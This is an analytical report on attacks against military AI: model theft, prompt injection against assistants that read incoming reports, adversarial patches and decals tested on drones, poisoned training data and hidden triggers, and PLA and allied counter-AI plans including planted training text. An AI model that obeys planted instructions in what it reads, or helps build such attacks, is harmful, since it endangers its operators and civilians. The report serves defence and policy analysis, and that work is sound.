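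Model theft mostly matters because it makes other attacks easier. An opponent with a copy of the weights can test thousands of paint patterns against the model before painting any vehicles. Stealing a model may not require breaking into a network. Ukrainian experts read the stored images and code on an unencrypted module from a Russian drone, and an opponent could do the same to an allied drone that crashed intact. An opponent who can only query a model can sometimes use its answers to build an imitation or recover some of the training data. Smith and Ingram cite attacks that rebuilt recognisable faces from a face-recognition model. A similar attack on a military model might reveal which vehicles allied sensors have photographed, and how well.

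Prompt injection needs the least access, since the attacker only has to get a language model to read some text. Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft 365's Copilot, an office assistant, that could have let attackers extract data through the documents it consulted. If a filter stops 99% of planted instructions and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 300 messages has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An assistant that summarises incoming reports for a headquarters may read 300 in a morning.

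Smith and Ingram argue that for intruders already inside a network, ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks common in academic journals. An intruder might slow the system down, or flood its operators with false alarms until they stop looking. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models. The attackers had exploited a file format that can run hidden code when someone loads the model. A year later people were still finding such models there. Engineers can check an outside model's digital signature and open it on an isolated machine first, much as they would with other software.

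### Evasion as a search for the worst small change

Let *x* again be a picture, *w* the model's weights and *f*(*x*, *w*) its answer. Let *y* be the correct label and *L* a number that measures how wrong the answer is. In evasion, the attacker looks for a change *d* that does as much damage as possible while staying small:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*, *w*), *y*) over all *d* with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e*

Here ‖*d*‖ is the size of the change and *e* is the largest size allowed. Researchers may define size as the biggest change to any single pixel or as the total change across the whole picture. Without a limit, an attacker could simply replace the picture.

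Small changes to a picture can change a model's answer because there are so many pixels. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for full brightness. A very simple model might multiply each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results to get a score for "tank". Suppose an attacker changes every number by 0.004, about one shade in 256, always in the direction that lowers the score. Nobody would notice, but the score would drop by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6, which could easily turn a confident "tank" into a confident "truck". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.016. Real models are more complicated, but they respond to very small changes in roughly this way. In a well-known example from 2013, an invisible change made a model classify a picture of a school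 bus as an ostrich.

The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate which way to change each pixel. An attacker without them usually trains a stand-in model and finds images that fool it, which often fool the real model too.

The obvious defence is to carry out the attack during training and teach the model to withstand it. This is adversarial training:

minimise over *w* the average of [ the maximum of *L*(*f*(*x* + *d*, *w*), *y*) over all *d* with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e* ]

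For each training picture, the software searches for the change *d* that most increases the model's error, as far as it can find one, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. If the search takes ten extra passes through the model, training takes roughly eleven times as much computing. The model also tends to lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded a programme on this kind of robustness.

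Adversarial training has a weakness that is hard to fix. The search during training finds a harmful change *d*, but not necessarily the worst one, so a more patient attacker may find one that the defenders missed. For years, researchers published defences that others soon broke, and some turned to methods that come with a proof of robustness.

### What a certified defence guarantees

Randomised smoothing, which dates from 2019, gives a guarantee that holds whatever method the attacker uses. Instead of classifying a picture once, the software makes perhaps 1,000 copies, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation σ, and the two leading labels win shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the votes, no change smaller than the radius *R* can alter the result, where

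*R* = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If the noise is 0.5, "tank" gets 90% of the votes and "truck" gets 10%, then *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. If the attacker shifts the picture slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies largely overlaps the old one, so most of the votes have to stay the same. A shift of size *r* leaves "tank" with at least Φ(1.28 − *r*/0.5) of the votes. This minimum is 75% at *r* = 0.3 and falls to 50% at *r* = 0.64, where the guarantee ends. In practice, engineers estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

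The guarantee is valid but covers very few of the changes that occur in pictures of a battlefield. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values in the picture. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, which gives a size of √3, or about 1.73, well outside the radius of 0.64. A tarpaulin that covers 2,000 pixels and changes each of their colour values by 0.3 gives a size of about 23, some 36 times the radius. A new camera angle changes almost every pixel, and if the typical change to a colour value is 0.1, the size is about 39.

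The model may still classify a tank under a tarpaulin as a tank, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. The certificate also doesn't show that the original answer was right. If the model mistakes a wooden decoy for a tank on 90% of the noisy copies, smoothing certifies that wrong answer as strongly as it would a correct one.

The method also has serious drawbacks on a drone. With 1,000 copies of each picture and 30 pictures a second, the onboard computer would have to run its model 30,000 times a second. Noise of 0.5 can wipe out fine detail, such as a vehicle only a few pixels long. Halving the noise would preserve more detail, but it would also halve the radius if the vote shares stayed the same. The guarantee is most relevant to an intruder who slightly alters images between the sensor and the model, and an intruder with that much access could usually do something worse.

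### The PLA's plan to attack data, algorithms and computing power

PLA writers have published ideas for attacks much blunter than invisible changes to pixels. They call the subject "counter-AI warfare", which for allies means attacks on their own AI. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a May 2025 PLA Daily article that divides an opponent's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, and argues that striking all three at once is the most reliable way to defeat it.

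To corrupt an opponent's data, PLA troops would use coatings and emitters to change how a vehicle appears to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and even to imitate the engine vibration of a different vehicle. They would also insert junk data. To defeat the algorithms, they would present misleading inputs and manoeuvre in ways not covered by the models' training data. To reduce the opponent's computing power, they would attack data centres and their links with missiles and cyberattacks. They would also fill the airwaves with noise and false signals so that the opponent's computers waste capacity sorting through them.

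Attacking all parts of an AI system at once makes sense because each part helps repair the others. If decoys fool a model, engineers can retrain it, but only with trustworthy pictures of the decoys and working computers. If a data centre goes down, smaller models in the field can keep working, provided their inputs have not been corrupted. But a combined attack would require hackers, electronic warfare units, missile crews and camouflage teams to act on the same timetable, which is hard for any army. Physical attacks on computing power, at least, are realistic, since Iranian drones struck data centres in the Gulf in 2026.

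The best-known example of the PLA's approach is an exercise at Zhurihe, a large training base in the Gobi Desert. According to Defense One, the Blue force, which plays the enemy in PLA exercises, fired on the Red force's artillery and appeared to destroy it battery by battery. When Blue's guns began to move to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and revealed that Blue had lost more than half of its firing units. Red's commander explained afterwards that he had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of troops and units. These had misled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting, and Blue had revealed its positions by firing at them.

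If a force has 20 guns and 40 decoys that the opponent's software can't distinguish from the guns, only a third of the opponent's strikes will be aimed at real guns, however accurate its missiles are. Each strike on a decoy also wastes a missile and exposes the launcher that fired it.

But the exercise is limited evidence about AI, because the explanation comes from the winning commander and the account doesn't separate mistakes by Blue's software from mistakes by its officers. Good decoys fooled gunners long before AI existed. To measure the software's share of the mistakes, the PLA would have to repeat the attack with human analysts choosing the targets. Zhurihe does show that the PLA practises deception against forces that use AI, rather than only discussing it in a newspaper article.

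In August 2023 a PLA air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its training, so that its pilots had to tell them apart. Chinese companies advertise camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, and one sells a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with moving parts, though this doesn't show that the PLA has bought any of these products. Lyle Goldstein of Brown University says in *How China's military might use anti-AI tactics* (Defense Priorities, 2025) that the PLA has been moving quickly towards such tactics, and highlights its mixture of "hard and soft" methods.

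The PLA also expects opponents to attack its own AI. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reviewed more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found that the PLA acknowledged manipulation by an adversary as a risk, along with malfunctions and biased data. PLA Daily has recommended that commanders practise overruling bad advice from AI systems. Since the PLA is preparing for such attacks, it is probably also serious about carrying them out.

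### RAND's doubts in 2022

Evasion attacks may not work outside a laboratory, even if the PLA wants to use them. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) did most to raise doubts about this. The study, from RAND, an American research organisation that works closely with the US armed forces, concluded that attacks designed to hide objects posed less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implied.

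In the researchers' scenario, a US force looks for one valuable enemy object using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio signals, while the enemy tries to keep it from being found. AI searches each feed, another program combines the results, and people check only what the software reports. Human review therefore can't catch an object that the software misses in every feed.

The first experiment measured how much the attacker needed to know. A model that classified small everyday pictures was right 73% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew its weights. Accuracy still fell to 18% when the attacker knew neither the training data nor the model's design, so secrecy helped, but far too little. The team also tried keeping spare models to replace one that the enemy had stolen. Splitting the training data among three models made each weaker, and their accuracy under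 the same uninformed attack was only 10 to 12%.

These attacks altered the digital images directly. To test a physical version, Zhang and colleagues fixed printed patches to a Jeep, laid others along its route, and drove it around a remote desert property while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet (120 m). They used three recognition models and assumed that the attacker knew everything about them. In digital tests, the patches cut detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep, they interfered with recognition only below about 100 feet (30 m), because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. Two of the models weren't designed for deserts and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building, so recognition was rather unreliable even without the patches.

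The team estimated that fooling a sensor from realistic distances, up to 250 km in their comparison, could require patches at least the size of football fields. The enemy also could not control the camera's angle of approach. Even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, at 30 frames a second the software would still recognise the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track it. This calculation assumes that each frame is independent. But the patch, the light and the angle barely change from one frame to the next, so the software's failures would tend to come in long runs, and the vehicle could stay hidden for longer than the calculation implies.

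Simple attacks often worked as well as sophisticated ones, or better. In a test on recordings of Mandarin speakers, a program identified the speaker correctly 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack reduced this to 70%, while adding plain static reduced it to 56% and lowering the recording quality reduced it to 32%. In simulated radar images, metal reflectors on top of vehicles cut a standard detection score from 57% to 32%. Retraining the model on images with reflectors brought the score back up to 56%. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which may draw attention to the vehicles they are meant to hide.

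The study is four years old and narrow in scope. Zhang and colleagues tested only attempts to hide and left decoys for later work. But decoys won the exercise at Zhurihe, so the study's reassuring conclusion doesn't apply to the method the PLA has practised. The researchers also wrote before armed forces began to use language models, and didn't consider planted instructions. They were mainly concerned with distant sensors, whereas many of the drones that now hunt for vehicles fly within a hundred metres of them.

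### Printed patches since then

More recent results broadly support the doubts about distance but suggest the attack is more serious at close range. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests with printed patches on real cars, filmed from a tenth-floor height of about 40 m and from a drone at about 60 m. In digital tests, the best arrangement was a set of strips around the car, which reduced the detector's confidence by 86%. On real cars, a large roof patch worked better. From 40 m, roof patches cut average confidence by between 66% and 80%. From 60 m the results were erratic, with one patch in the shade cutting confidence by 79% and another in sunlight by only 25%.

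Those are large effects at heights where RAND's patches had failed, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The patches were more than a metre long and covered much of the roof, and the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, YOLOv3, which was already several years old. Some of the drop may come from covering the roof, because a random pattern reduced confidence by 29% in the digital tests. The paper's table of physical results also cites another work, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

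In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) compared each designed decal with an ordinary one of the same size to account for the effect of covering the roof. They also measured which colours their printer could produce and used only those in the designs. In simulation, the designed decals barely outperformed the ordinary ones against four models that draw boxes around vehicles, by 2.6 percentage points at most. They did much better against some models that label a picture pixel by pixel.

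The decal's success depended heavily on the camera's height and angle. Against one of the pixel-labelling models, it succeeded in 69% of cases when the camera was almost directly overhead at 19 to 30 m, but in under 4% at 50 to 63 m. Across all heights, it never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical. Many attack drones fly low, which would help a roof decal, but they approach from the side, and such a shallow angle would make the decal nearly useless.

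The simulation also suggests why dramatic pictures in academic papers can mislead. Printable decals each designed for one particular photograph defeated the model in all 24 cases tried. A single decal meant to work on every vehicle, from every height, succeeded in 42% of the same cases. The lower figure is more relevant to a battlefield, where nobody knows in advance exactly which picture the drone will take.

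Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated heights. If those were independent trials, an attack with a 13.3% success rate would still fail all 21 about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out the 12.1% rate that the simulation had predicted. The photographs also came from only seven different poses, which makes them less informative than 21 separate trials. The decal worked in one picture taken from closer than the simulated range.

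*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100% success rate in a physical test with a projector and 3D-printed vehicles 18 cm long, but the evidence behind that figure is limited. The test used few pictures, and in one part of it a vehicle counted as hidden if the detector's confidence fell below 0.806. Some vehicles with scores of up to 0.71 therefore counted as hidden. An operator intent on finding tanks would set a lower threshold, which would detect such vehicles but also produce more false alarms.

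None of these tests involved a military system in use, and the vehicles mostly sat still in good light. The tests suggest that a determined opponent with a copy of the model, or a similar one, could sometimes hide a vehicle from a drone that is close and nearly overhead. There is much less reason to expect printed patterns to work against a distant aircraft or several kinds of sensor together. For most purposes, a net, a shed or an inflatable tank is cheaper and doesn't depend on the software.

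### Are the weaknesses new, and can engineers fix them?

Kunertova plays down the novelty of these attacks in a study for the Atlantic Council. Policy specialists and academics tested the study's initial conclusions at a workshop on two cases, one about autonomous weapons and the other about a decision-support system. Finally, the project team built scenarios of the future. In the one they judged most plausible, careful ordinary cybersecurity and a reliable power supply keep the problems manageable.

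The experts named four attacks on military AI as the most likely: blinding sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. None requires an attacker to calculate changes to an image, and three would have been familiar to intelligence officers in the 1980s. This agrees with Smith and Ingram's technical findings.

The finding that people are the weakest part rests on the dangers of phishing, manipulation, biased judgement and the loss of skills as machines take over more tasks. Recent intrusions support at least the concern about phishing, since the Russian group that stole drone software got in mainly by deceiving people. But the ranking compares unlike things, because a person is usually the way in, while data and weights are what the attacker damages or takes once inside. If an engineer opens a forged email and the intruders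 then poison a training set, it is unclear whether the weak part was the engineer or the data. Workshop participants who work on policy may also find it easier to picture a careless colleague than a flaw in a set of weights. The ranking is a good reason to train staff, but not to neglect the models.

CSET's primer is more pessimistic about the technology itself, arguing that engineers often can't patch a flaw in a model as they would patch ordinary software. A flaw in ordinary software is often a specific mistake, such as a missing check, and correcting it stops the attack. A model's error on a painted tank doesn't come from a line of code that a programmer can correct in this way. The primer also says that attackers can exploit some flaws with little or no access to the victim's network, that defenders appear to be losing, and that protection will have to come mostly from the wider system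 around the model.

Engineers can usually fix a system's weakness to an attack they have just seen, but they can't guarantee that it will withstand the next one. In RAND's experiment with radar reflectors, retraining repaired nearly all of the damage from one kind of reflector that the engineers already knew about. An opponent can switch to a different shape or pattern, and the engineers have to notice the failure before they can collect new examples and retrain. Zhang and colleagues thought that developing a fix might take days or weeks and updating the software might take hours, but that the time needed to notice the problem was unpredictable and depended partly on luck.

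The two positions are therefore closer than they sound. Kunertova's claim that AI brings no new kinds of vulnerability holds up well for stolen weights, poisoned data and infected files. It fits evasion and prompt injection badly, since neither requires a break-in. Evasion is new only by the standards of cybersecurity, though, as armies have long dealt with camouflage and decoys without expecting a permanent fix. Prompt injection has fewer precedents, because a human clerk may believe a forged report but is unlikely to obey an instruction hidden in it.

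## Counter-AI: acting against an opponent's AI

Allied strategists have proposed using many of the same methods against Chinese AI that the PLA plans to use against allied AI. The proposals range from inflatable decoy launchers to export controls on chips. Not everyone uses "counter-AI" to mean such measures. Jennifer Ewbank, who led digital transformation at the CIA, argued for counter-AI in The Cipher Brief in 2025, but most of her advice is about protecting America's own systems. A budget for "counter-AI" may therefore not pay for any action against an opponent's AI.

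### The case for deceiving, flooding and starving AI

Chuck de Caro, who once researched information warfare for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, called in March 2025 for a US doctrine of "AI counter measures" to "blunt AI systems out of Beijing". He proposed four approaches in C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site. American agencies would plant misleading text for Chinese language models to learn from, look for flaws caused by how the PLA is organised, and exploit the biases of Chinese leaders, such as Xi's hurry to modernise the PLA by 2027. They would also attack the hardware, for example by cutting off a data centre's power and cooling or burning out a drone's chips with microwaves.

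An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that Australia can't match the great powers in AI and should specialise in breaking theirs. It cites about $875 billion of American spending on AI in 2022 and $242 billion of Chinese spending, but those figures are roughly the two countries' entire defence budgets. A table in the essay puts pledged American research spending on defence AI at $0.8 billion to $2.5 billion a year. Australia is still far behind, with $0.5 billion over a decade for its Next Generation Technologies Fund, but the gap is much smaller than the essay suggests.

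The essay proposes two stopgaps. To create a "data desert", Australian forces would jam sensors, send false signals, stay silent and remove doctrine from public websites, leaving an opponent's models little usable data. Under "inverse logic", they would flood those models with inputs unlike anything in their training data, such as decoys that fit no category, drones that fly like flocks of birds and false fleet movements. The intended result is "analysis paralysis".

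A classifier does the same number of calculations for every picture and always produces scores, so a strange picture doesn't paralyse it. The overload comes later, when software has to match marks on the map to ships. Ten new marks can match ten existing tracks in 3.6 million ways. Good software doesn't try them all, but it makes more mistakes as the map fills up, and someone has to send a drone or assign an analyst to check each doubtful track. Flooding a system works mainly by using up drones, analysts and missiles. Starving a system of data is hard to hide, because a jammer is a strong transmitter that reveals its position, and an area with no data attracts attention.

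Probasco and colleagues are more restrained and don't recommend a particular technique. They advise the United States to invest in deception and counter-sensing, especially at sea and in space, and to prepare to counter Chinese decision-support systems while talking to China about using them responsibly. In the 2026 RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions and cautions that researchers are still at an early stage of understanding how AI will change war.

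### Radar chaff as a precedent

De Caro's historical model is chaff, the strips of aluminium foil that Allied bombers dropped in the Second World War to blind German radar. The physicist Joan Curran worked out the best size and shape for the strips. A strip about half as long as a radar's wavelength reflects its signal strongly, so a cloud of them produced thousands of false echoes. The British had chaff ready well over a year before they first used it, over Hamburg in July 1943. They held it back because they feared Germany would copy it. German night fighters soon received a radar with a much longer wavelength, which the existing strips barely affected. The British learned how to jam it only after a fighter carrying it landed in England by mistake in July 1944.

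Chaff shows that cheap false signals can defeat an expensive sensor, at least for some months. But anyone with a receiver can measure a radar's wavelength, whereas a model's weights stay on the opponent's computers. Chaff cut to the right length works against every radar on that wavelength, while a pattern that fools one model may not fool another. An attacker also usually can't see a model's output to learn whether the attack is working, as the British could by listening to German controllers. Chaff falls to the ground within hours, but false text can stay on the internet for years, where anyone's software may read it.

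### Eighty decoys among twenty targets

Physical decoys resemble chaff more closely than planted text does. Suppose an allied force has 20 missile launchers and sets out 80 decoys. If the opponent's recogniser detects 90% of the real launchers and mistakes half of the decoys for launchers, it reports 58 launchers, of which only 18 (31%) are real. If engineers improve it so that it mistakes only 10% of the decoys for launchers, it reports 26 launchers, of which 18 (69%) are real.

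In general, the share of reports that are right is

*R* × *a* / (*R* × *a* + *D* × *b*)

where *R* and *D* are the numbers of real targets and decoys, and *a* and *b* are the shares of each that the recogniser accepts. Only the product *D* × *b* matters on the decoys' side. After the improvement, the force would need 400 decoys instead of 80 to push the figure back down to 31%.

The benefit depends on how many missiles the opponent has. Suppose every missile destroys whatever it is aimed at. With 20 missiles and the original recogniser, the opponent would destroy about six launchers on average. With 58 missiles, it could fire at everything on the list and destroy 18 launchers, so the decoys would have used up 40 missiles but saved no launchers. An opponent short of missiles can make the recogniser stricter. If the recogniser then accepts half of the launchers and 10% of the decoys, it reports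 ten launchers and eight decoys. The opponent can destroy all ten launchers, but the other ten are safe until it finds them some other way.

A second sensor also makes decoys less effective. If an infrared camera accepts the same shares of real targets and decoys as the first sensor, and makes errors independently of it, then reports limited to objects that both accept are right about 45% of the time. A heater inside each decoy could cancel that gain. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* distinguishes physical deception, such as decoys and false positions, from technical deception, which imitates the signals of a real target. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an exercise in which an American brigade combined the two in a decoy command post that drew the opposing side's attention. This kind of deception targets commanders and their intelligence staff, so the exercise is better evidence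 about misleading people than about misleading software.

Imperfect decoys can still work. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that even an advanced opponent will have jammed links, contested satellites, and too little computing power and too few analysts to examine everything closely. It also identifies the approval process as an obstacle, since US Army commanders need permission for even small deceptions meant to protect their own units. If permission takes two days, a battalion may no longer need the decoy.

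### Will it work on a model nobody has seen?

Allied engineers can sometimes learn a lot about an opponent's model, as Ukrainian experts did from crashed Russian drones. The PLA has asked suppliers for DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek publishes weights that anyone can download and test. But the PLA may retrain a public model on its own images, and a later update may remove a weakness the engineers were relying on.

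De Caro would also look for clues in the PLA's organisation, based on Conway's law, the idea that organisations design systems that copy their own lines of communication. He cites Google's Gemini image generator, which produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers in 2024, as a warning to dogmatic developers. The example is weak support for his plan because millions of people could try Gemini and see its errors, but outsiders can't experiment with the PLA's software. Conway's law may be more useful for guessing where weaknesses are. If the Chinese navy and air force share data reluctantly, the links between their systems are a sensible place to look.

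A deception is more likely to fool several models if it imitates a real object than if it exploits a quirk of one model. A heated inflatable launcher with a radio transmitter gives off much the same signals as a real launcher, so it can fool old and new models as well as human analysts. The effect of a printed pattern depends much more on the particular model.

Making an AI system err in some way is easier than making it err in a chosen way, as Kwik (2024) notes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a study of the law on tricks against AI. Making an enemy turret fire at its owner's tanks might require a hidden trigger planted during training. Lowering the turret's accuracy might take only some poisoned data, and the owner may then withdraw the turret because nobody trusts it.

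How long a trick works depends mostly on how soon the opponent notices it, which RAND's researchers thought unpredictable. A pattern that works for two weeks could cover most of a three-week war but would hardly matter in a three-year one. Planners therefore have reason to save their best tricks for the opening days, as the British saved chaff. But a trick tested only in a laboratory may fail in combat, and the opponent's satellites may observe a full rehearsal. This is less of a problem with decoys because crews can also change them, by adding a heater or moving them every night.

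An opponent who has seen through a decoy will want to keep that secret, so allied planners should be careful about assuming that a decoy has worked because the opponent shows no sign of having detected it.

### Planted text and who else reads it

De Caro suggests giving weapons ambiguous names so that Chinese software retrieves the wrong material. He proposes naming a new American fighter "Stormy Daniels", after the adult-film actress. But in most of his own examples of confusing names, the search succeeds. Searching for "Flying Prostitute" finds the B-26 bomber, and searching for "Tonopah" with "Goatsucker" finds the F-117 stealth fighter. Current language models are even better at using context to distinguish an aircraft from a person with the same name.

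Filling the internet with false technical data might work better, but Western companies collect training text from many of the same websites as Chinese ones. De Caro notes that even American intelligence systems with no internet connection can be affected when they update from online sources. He finds this encouraging because isolated Chinese systems could be reached in the same way, but it is also a good reason for caution. Allied analysts, journalists and voters could end up with false figures about their own side's weapons. Altering records inside a closed PLA database would be easier to contain, though it would first require breaking in.

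Data deserts have drawbacks too. Deleting doctrine from public websites does not affect the copies an opponent has already made, and it makes it harder for allied officers to get access to the doctrine. The Australian essay warns that the approach could undermine transparency and the trust of coalition partners. It calls for clear limits on both of its ideas and a review after each use to look for harm to civilian systems or to allies.

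### When a misled system makes a crisis worse

Misleading a recogniser during a war may save launchers, but it is much more dangerous to mislead a system that advises leaders on whether a war is about to begin. Suppose the crisis-forecasting software that the PLA has requested starts with odds of 1 to 99 that an attack is imminent. Allied forces set up decoy launchers, transmit false radio traffic and simulate a fleet leaving port to protect their real ships from a first strike. If each clue is five times as likely before an attack as otherwise, and the system treats the three as independent, the odds rise to 125 to 99, or about 56%. The system then recommends preparing for war because of a deception that was meant to be defensive.

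Chinese software could also make the opposite mistake. If it learns from past cases that allied movements are often fake, it may discount a real withdrawal meant to calm a crisis. Probasco and colleagues warn that the United States may need new ways to send credible signals if China relies on AI to interpret them.

The Australian essay also warns that an AI system faced with erratic inputs may turn to aggressive, high-risk behaviour. It gives no example, and a system could just as easily become cautious or stop giving advice. This uncertainty is the problem, because the deceiver can't test how the opponent's system will react. Kunertova adds that leaders under time pressure may rely more heavily on AI outputs that are already compromised.

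Errors in the first assessment can also spread to everything that follows. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, describes a system that proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius because it is the only one available in time, and updates its estimate of civilian harm. If deception has corrupted the system's information about who is in the building, the new estimate will also be wrong. An officer would see a precise figure and have little reason to doubt it.

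Planners should therefore treat systems that guide weapons differently from systems that judge an opponent's intentions, and keep deception well away from nuclear warning systems. This would mean giving up some deceptions that might work, but the benefit of making an opponent waste missiles does not justify the risk that a misled warning system could start a war.

### Ruses, perfidy and redirected fire

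Deceiving an enemy is generally lawful. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, part of a legal guide from the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation among permitted ruses. But perfidy is forbidden. It means leading an enemy to believe that the law requires them to protect someone, intending to betray that trust, for example by posing as Red Cross staff to kill. The main treaty on these rules is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which most states have ratified, but not the United States.

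| Trick | Likely legal position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inflatable launcher in an empty field | Permitted ruse | An ordinary decoy |
| Pattern that hides soldiers from a recogniser | Probably a permitted ruse | Resembles camouflage |
| Pattern that makes software label attacking soldiers as Red Cross staff | Possibly perfidy | Unclear whether fooling a machine counts |
| Objects that make civilians look armed, handed out to get them shot | Unlawful attack on civilians | The harm is the purpose |
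| Interference that makes a weapon miss | Often a permitted countermeasure | Depends on the intended and foreseeable harm |

In 2017, MIT researchers 3D-printed a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90% certainty, even when they rotated it. In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Kwik imagines an army handing out such turtles at a market so that the enemy's autonomous guns shoot the shoppers. He argues that the army handing out the turtles would itself be attacking civilians, using the enemy's guns.

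The harder case is an army that only wants to divert fire from itself and doesn't care where it goes. During the Second World War, the British fed Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Under the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide by legal experts, a hacker who chooses a weapon's targets or intends it to strike indiscriminately would be responsible as an attacker. If the hacker merely foresees indiscriminate strikes, the duties of an attacker seem to stay with the weapon's owner, though the hacker may still breach the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* raises the same question about Ukraine, where electronic warfare makes incoming missiles miss.

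This matters even for simple measures such as decoys. In the example above, up to 40 missiles are aimed at decoys. They would hit only sand if the decoys were in a desert, but may kill residents if the decoys were beside a village. A force that can choose should put its decoys in the desert, and both the law and common decency support that choice.

The law is unsettled on whether misleading a machine counts as perfidy. Jonathan Kwik asks this about an autonomous tank, and whether the answer changes if a commander reads the AI's output before deciding. Soldiers who use a pattern to mislead the tank may not know why it works, because they can't see that the tank has labelled them "Red Cross". According to Völkerrechtsblog, Kwik is helping to draft a manual on the international law of AI in warfare, a project that runs until 2027.

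De Caro writes that the developers of a technology that poses an existential threat become strategic targets. He cites the killing of Iranian nuclear scientists and suggests that some advances in AI may meet a similar response. This comes close to proposing attacks that would normally be unlawful. Civilian engineers are generally protected from attack unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and writing software in a laboratory would not normally qualify.

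### How experts ranked responses to a drone attack

Participants in the Atlantic Council workshop behind Kunertova's study considered a scenario in which a mass of AI-enabled drones made a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region. They ranked seven possible responses by how likely each seemed to escalate the conflict.

| Response | How the participants saw it |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic action | Among the first choices |
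| Electronic warfare | Among the first choices, often alongside diplomacy |
| Conventional strikes | Second line |
| Cyberattack | Second line |
| Directed-energy weapons | Second line |
| Economic sanctions | A medium-term tool, too slow for the moment |
| Nuclear weapon designed for its electromagnetic pulse | Least likely and most escalatory; unacceptable over NATO territory |

The list mixes how dangerous a response is with how much the participants liked it. Sanctions, for example, ranked low because they are slow, not because they would start a wider war. Electronic warfare ranked well even though jamming has little effect on drones that steer themselves, and that limited effect may be partly why it seemed safe. Deception was not among the seven options.

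The participants thought that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties mattered more for escalation than whether an attack used AI. By that reasoning, decoys on allied soil carry little risk of escalation once a war has begun. Destroying the cooling system of a data centre near Beijing would carry a greater risk because it would be an attack on the Chinese mainland, regardless of what the data centre was used for.

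### Denying chips and limiting copies

Governments can also try to prevent an opponent from building good AI by controlling its access to chips, whereas decoys work against AI that is already in use.

| Approach | What it limits | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | The value of a model in use | At once | The opponent can learn to recognise them |
| Chip controls | Training and large-scale use of models | Over months or years | Smuggling, remote access, domestic chips |
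| Limits on copying | Cheap imitation of leading models | Over months | Hard to tell copying from ordinary use |
| Agreed limits | Uses that both sides fear | After negotiation | Hard to verify |

The United States began banning exports of the most advanced chips to China in 2022. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and for Chinese language models trained on American hardware, and concluded that looser controls would help the PLA. Export controls do little to restrict the cheap modules that guide small drones.

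Chinese companies have also used advanced chips through data centres abroad. A new American rule requires licences for chips in data centres that supply these companies with significant computing power (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). The Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). Even then, Moonshot's existing models would keep working.

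Copying can make up for some of the missing chips. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", so they don't need to steal the teacher's weights. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls distillation a major reason why the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one popular ranking fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quotes an American official who considers distillation the main reason, but also two people familiar with Chinese developers who call it one factor among several.

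Distillation costs more than Elbaum's clearest figure suggests. He writes that Stanford researchers reproduced similar abilities for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. The $600 covered only the last step, in which the researchers took Llama, already trained at Meta's expense, and taught it with answers from an OpenAI model. A country without chips would still need a capable model to start from, which is one reason to keep chip controls even if copying is widespread.

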